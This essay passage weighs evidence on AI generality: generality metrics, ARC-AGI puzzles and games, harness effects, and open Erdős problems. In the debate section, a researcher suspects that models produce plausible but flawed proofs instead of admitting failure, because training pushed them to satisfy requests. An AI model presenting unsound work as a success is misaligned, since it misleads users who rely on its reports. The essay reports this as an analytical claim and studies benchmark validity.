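The general factor is still useful despite these explanations. If a model does well on four benchmarks, the positive manifold gives a reason to expect a good score on a fifth of a similar kind. It is a weaker guide to tasks for which nobody has collected data or tuned a model. The prediction can fail even among existing tests. Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, though from few models.

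### Separating generality from capability

A factor analysis needs many systems, so it cannot show how general any one of them is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure that needs only one. Under this measure, a system is fully general if it solves every task up to some difficulty, however low. An assistant that reliably does a wide range of simple tasks can therefore be more general than a specialist that solves much harder tasks in one field.

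Let ψ(h) be the share of problems of difficulty h that the system solves. Its capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ψ(h)dh

To see whether the successes are concentrated on the easier problems, they weight each success by its difficulty and calculate a spread S:

M = ∫hψ(h)dh

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/S. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 4, and four invented systems have the following success rates.

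| System | Difficulty 0 to 2 | Difficulty 2 to 4 | Capability Ψ | M | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 2 | 2 | 0 | infinite |
| B | 90% | 10% | 2 | 2.4 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| D | 0% | 100% | 2 | 6 | 2.83 | 0.35 |

All four systems solve half of the problems and have the same capability, but they would be very different to work with. A user of System A can tell from a problem's difficulty whether the system will solve it. System C might solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one. Melanie Mitchell calls this kind of unevenness jagged.

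Dhar and colleagues' related measure can penalise a system for solving harder problems in addition to easier ones, but this one does not, because any system that solves every problem up to some difficulty and none above it has zero spread, whatever its capability.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale generality to run from −1 to 1, with 0 for a system whose success doesn't depend on difficulty. Among 496 people given mazes to solve, generality averaged 0.31 and was almost unrelated to capability. About 13% had negative scores, so they tended to fail more on the easier mazes. The researchers also compared how well 48 people and 12 computer programs continued series of letters. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet solved some difficult series but failed on simple ones with other patterns, and were less general than most of the people. On another test, however,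 simple learning programs had about the same capability as people and were more general.

The weakness of the measure is that someone has to decide what counts as difficult. In a comparison of 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, more capable programs tended to be less general when difficulty depended on how many similar flowers belonged to other species (a correlation of −0.32). The relationship almost vanished (0.11) when difficulty depended on how many questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower. The choice is even harder for language models, because problems that are easy for people may be hard for them. A model whose failures look irregular on a human scale of difficulty might look regular on a scale that reflected, say, how often each kind of problem appeared in its training data. Such a scale would make its failures easier to predict, but would also make a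 model with narrow training look general.

Like Dhar and colleagues' measure, this one depends on which tasks are included, so it supports claims about general capability only if the tasks are varied.

### Is human intelligence itself specialised?

Some researchers deny that people are a good example of generality. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that evolution adapted people to the tasks that mattered for survival. They say we seem general to ourselves only because we cannot see our blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history but plays much worse than an ordinary chess program. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

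They would replace the goal of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any important task people can do, and learn useful tasks people can't do. Progress towards it would mean learning new tasks faster, which is similar to Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficiency of learning.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every possible environment. They argue that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

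That is true, but most possible problems have no pattern that anyone could learn, so failing at them is a poor reason to call people specialised. Carlsen's losses to computers also show a limit of capability rather than a lack of generality. People can learn chess, tax law and the violin, none of which evolution prepared them for, so human learning extends well beyond the tasks that shaped it. The claim about unlimited resources helps Hassabis and Musk less, because a very slow learner could satisfy it and still be useless in practice. A better test is how many new domains a learner can master with a realistic amount of practice.

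Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will win because a system with limited resources can devote less to each task as the number of tasks grows. This is right if the tasks have nothing in common. When tasks share elements, learning one also teaches part of another, so a broad learner may need fewer resources in total than separate specialists would. The size of this reduction depends on the tasks, and the human training studies suggest that it can be close to zero for chess and reading.

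Both sides treat learning as central, which fits the human evidence better than treating transfer or correlated scores as the mark of general intelligence. To test a machine's ability to learn, researchers would give it a limited amount of instruction in a subject that is new to it and measure how much it learns.

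## Do tasks designed to be new settle the question?

Edited problems rarely rule out the coverage explanation, since a model may have trained on similar problems and edits. A more direct test uses a task that the training data cannot have contained, either because the testers invented it and kept it secret or because nobody yet knows the answer.

### Secret puzzles

Chollet designed the best-known tests of this type to go with his definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. The first, now called ARC-AGI-1, appeared in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with an unstated rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, only ideas that small children have, for example that objects persist or that one shape can be inside another. Every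 puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles used for official scores are secret.

Keeping the puzzles secret was not enough to make the test a good measure of general ability. The entries in a 2020 competition together solved 49% of the secret puzzles, mostly by trying enormous numbers of possible rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) introduced harder puzzles that combine several rules. In one, the grid contains coloured shapes of various sizes and a rectangular frame with holes. The solver must crop the grid to the frame, resize each shape and put it into the hole with the same outline. The designers also removed puzzles that were too alike, judging two to be redundant if one program would probably solve both.

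Each puzzle in the final test sets was solved by at least two members of the public, and people correctly solved about two-thirds of the test grids they attempted. In May 2025 the best models, including OpenAI's o3, scored 3.0%, which Chollet and colleagues regarded as no better than noise. By the end of the year Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 31%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, and that September OpenAI reported a score of 95% for its own new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

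### New items in a familiar format

Two of the people behind the test doubt that better reasoning about new problems explains the whole rise. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, argue that models can now "overfit" even to a test whose answers they have never seen. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles in the ARC format, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a secret puzzle would still be new to the model but would seldom differ much from those it had practised.

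Their evidence comes from Gemini 3's written reasoning. ARC files store colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. Gemini received only grids of numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC or colours, yet it wrote about green and magenta and matched them to the right numbers. This shows that its training data included ARC material. That material could have been the public puzzles, which had been online since 2019, so the evidence doesn't establish that Google trained Gemini on millions of imitations. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or measure how much it helped.

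ARC-AGI-2's makers closely matched the difficulty of its public and secret puzzle sets so that a score on one would predict a score on the other. This makes scores easier to compare, but it also makes practising on imitations of the public puzzles more useful as preparation for the secret ones.

Ordinary games have the same problem. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. The model can't have read a guide to that game, but the game is a sequel, and people had been writing about the first one for years.

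Practice with a format can still produce a real ability to learn, as varied training did in the regression experiment by Raventós and colleagues. Practice on enough grid puzzles might do something similar. The resulting skill would work on puzzles nobody had seen but might not extend beyond coloured grids.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, released a third version that replaces puzzles with small games. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to experiment to find out what each does. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

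The designers checked that two games were different enough by asking whether one program could play both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games probably had too much in common. They released 25 games to the public and kept back 110, which they made harder and unlike the public ones. These precautions deal with the weakness of ARC-AGI-2, but the designers compared the games only with one another and with existing video games. They could not compare them with what companies had used for training.

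The score for a level depends on how many actions the model needs:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions a fairly typical successful person took on a first attempt, and a is the number the model took. A model scores 25% if it needs twice as many actions as the person and 1% if it needs ten times as many, so trying everything at random scores almost nothing. Later levels count for more, and the total cannot exceed 100%.

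| Date (2026) | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Official ("Standard") | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | With OpenAI's own context management | 99.9% |

The first score depends slightly on the scoring rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% for Opus 4.6 in March, when the foundation compared models with the second-best of ten people. The top score it reported was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under either set of rules, no model could play the games in any useful sense.

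Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person would finish them all. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones.

Newer models have appeared since September, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Neither seems to have a published ARC-AGI-3 score yet, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* compares them on a different index.

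### The harness or the model?

The two September scores come from the same model in different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model. Among other things, it controls what information carries over from one request to the next.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. When the record of play became too long, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, and the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its explanation is plausible, since a person who forgot every plan after each move would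 also play badly.

Chollet largely accepted this. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said that general settings available to every customer are fair, but harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark are not. An earlier trial shows why the distinction matters. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it, because the strategy people had worked out for some games did not fit that one.

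GPT-6 Astra's results revived the argument. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model write notes and choose which to keep, while its "Provider Adapter" also uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's reasoning and condense long conversations. Astra's headline scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Those runs used different levels of reasoning effort, but with both at maximum effort, the scores were still 62.7% and 98.6%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that an assembled system, rather than the model alone, scored 99.9%.

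This claim is right about the score but gives the harness too much credit for Astra's ability. With the Standard harness, changing only the model raised the score from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. With OpenAI's memory settings, Sol reached just 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra finished nearly everything in the harder hidden set, so better memory alone can't explain Astra's success. The adapter helps a model remember but contains no information about the games. The lower score is the right one for comparing models from different companies, and the higher one is probably a better guide to what Astra can learn in this format.

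TNW also reports that an Nvidia harness enabled Claude Opus 5 to clear every level. That result is hard to weigh without knowing how much of the engineers' own understanding of the games went into the harness.

### What a high score leaves open

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the result as a step change. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected action counts to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games. But it says it is not claiming Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

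Counting actions also leaves out a model's prior practice, which Chollet's own definition of intelligence takes into account. The count starts when the game does, so a model that had played a million similar games in training would look like a fast learner. The count doesn't measure computation either. Astra's maximum-effort run with the adapter cost about $315 per game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

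The foundation calls training on imitation games "domain-specific overfitting" and says that its official scores should cover only systems that no one has specially prepared. It cannot enforce this without access to the companies' training data. Someone could also prepare a model without copying any particular game, by rewarding it for exploring, guessing hidden rules and correcting itself in many invented games.

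Some evidence suggests that this happened with Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its score on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 only tied with two other leading models, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

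Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, although his test cannot identify what Anthropic used. The model probably did recognise the type of game, since it is hard to see how else it could know the rules before its first move. But a person who has played many video games would recognise it too, and we wouldn't call that cheating. The poor result on the unfamiliar combination is more worrying, because general learning ability should help most there. That result comes from a single game, though, and ARC Prize studied Opus 5's play and attributed its gains to stronger logical reasoning.

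The rise from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months is good evidence that models got much better at learning unfamiliar games of this type, but it can't show how much they would have improved if the format had stayed secret.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved mathematics offers a different guarantee of novelty. If nobody has proved a theorem, no proof of it can be in the training data.

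This guarantee holds only if the listed problems are really unsolved. Many recent attempts involve problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of them. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the main list, had marked them as open only because he did not know of a solution. He explained that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them.

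On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten new mathematical results from Astra, a then-unreleased model, with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A Lean proof removes the need to trust the model's argument, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. One earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem is hard to describe as repeating known answers. According to Quanta Magazine, it used a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem before, and related techniques solved other important problems within days.

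A list of successes doesn't show how often a model succeeds. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI also tried other major problems without success but did not say how many. Ten solutions from 20 attempts would mean something very different from ten out of 10,000. The choice of problem also matters. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that other models could produce at least one of the results once people pointed them at the right problem. By then everyone knew that the problem had a solution within reach, which is useful information.

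*FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, deals with both difficulties. Adamczewski and Bloom chose its 68 problems for interest and difficulty from the 652 on Bloom's list that were open in August 2026. Five AI systems attempted the same problems, with $300 to spend on each, and had to prove or disprove every conjecture in Lean. Astra solved two of the 68 (3%).

Epoch AI gives each model one attempt per problem and up to 72 hours to work on it. By late October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, including some found without AI. None of the solutions dates from before June 2026, the latest published knowledge cutoff of any tested model. A forgotten paper could still contain an answer, though this is less likely for problems that a specialist picked by hand.

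The two successes are strong evidence against recall, because there was apparently no existing solution to recall. The 66 failures are weak evidence about whether Astra is generally capable. Most professional mathematicians would probably solve none of these problems in three days, and no one doubts their general intelligence. A fairer comparison would give experts in the relevant fields the same problems, budget and time.

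The successes are weaker evidence against coverage. Mathematics is one of the subjects developers have prepared their models for most thoroughly, and it has a huge literature and answers that a machine can check. A model that has learned thousands of methods may prove a new theorem by combining familiar ones. This takes more than having seen similar questions, since many experts know the methods and had not found the combination. But such a proof is evidence about new problems in a well-covered subject, and much weaker evidence about subjects that training left out.

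### Does success on many tasks predict success on new ones?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with his fellow AI researcher Abram Demski from 2025, objected to a common argument about progress. He summarises it in three steps:

1. AI systems keep learning to do new tasks.
2. They may still do much worse on truly novel or creative tasks.
3. Current research will soon produce systems that succeed at those too, because the list of tasks keeps growing.

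Benson-Tilsen asked what justifies the last step. A growing list of successes is good evidence about tasks like those on the list, but the disputed tasks are the ones unlike them. He distinguished having an idea for oneself from copying it. A child forms the concept of a chair mostly by dealing with chairs, and learns the word afterwards. He thought that language models did not get their concepts this way. He also proposed a demanding comparison between a model and a person who knew everything the model knows. He thought this person would be far better at novel tasks.

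Demski agreed about the weaknesses and gave two examples of his own. A model could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, as well as a textbook could, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly unusual way. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, he usually got a plausible one with an elementary error, which was harder to spot when the model was newer.

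He doubted these weaknesses were permanent. Developers had already changed their methods twice, first by training models for conversation and then by rewarding correct reasoning. He suspected the bad proofs came partly from training that pushed models to satisfy a request instead of admitting failure. He also thought models might reach what he called the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from combining what people already know. Models learn inefficiently, but he pointed to researchers who had matched GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, using about as much text as a person encounters.

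Another participant, Mateusz, compared this optimism to whack-a-mole. He argued that Demski could suggest a fix for every weakness someone named, but should expect others that nobody had named yet. Demski answered that AI developers can try again after each failure, so they don't need one solution that covers everything.

Models have since improved in two of the areas where Demski said they were weak. His example about proofs is the most outdated, since Astra has produced proofs of open problems that pass a mechanical check, which would catch an elementary error. He also said people were better at the ARC puzzles, and models have now largely mastered the first two versions. His category theory example concerned models that answered without long reasoning, and he said at the time that he had not repeated it with reasoning models.

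Benson-Tilsen's question about the third step is harder to dismiss. The new successes came in mathematics and grid games, where a computer can check results and developers can generate endless practice. A proof that combines known methods also fits Demski's deductive closure, and need not involve the kind of original concept Benson-Tilsen had in mind. However, if every success is called "not truly novel" once a model achieves it, his claim predicts nothing. He would need to say in advance which tasks require ideas a model cannot get by combining old ones.

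### How much of the coverage explanation survives

The results are strong evidence against a strict version of the coverage explanation, according to which a model can do only what it has practised. Astra worked out the rules of games that ARC Prize had kept secret, and proved or disproved two previously open mathematical conjectures.

A looser version remains plausible, in which practice with a format, or with the methods of a subject, determines where a model can solve new problems. Chollet and colleagues took a similar view in January 2026, writing that reasoning models work reliably where they have enough background knowledge and a way to check answers. Astra's later successes fall within those conditions.

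Even a score of 99.9% does not settle the question. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a generally capable system has a 90% chance of mastering ARC-AGI-3, and a system that has practised on many similar games but learns little else has a 75% chance. Success then favours general capability by only 1.2 to 1. If no developer had known about the test's format, the chances might be 80% and 20%, and success would favour general capability by 4 to 1. Witness was closer to such a test than ARC-AGI-3 was, and Opus 5 lost most of its advantage there. A score for Astra on a test of that kind would be more informative than another near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.
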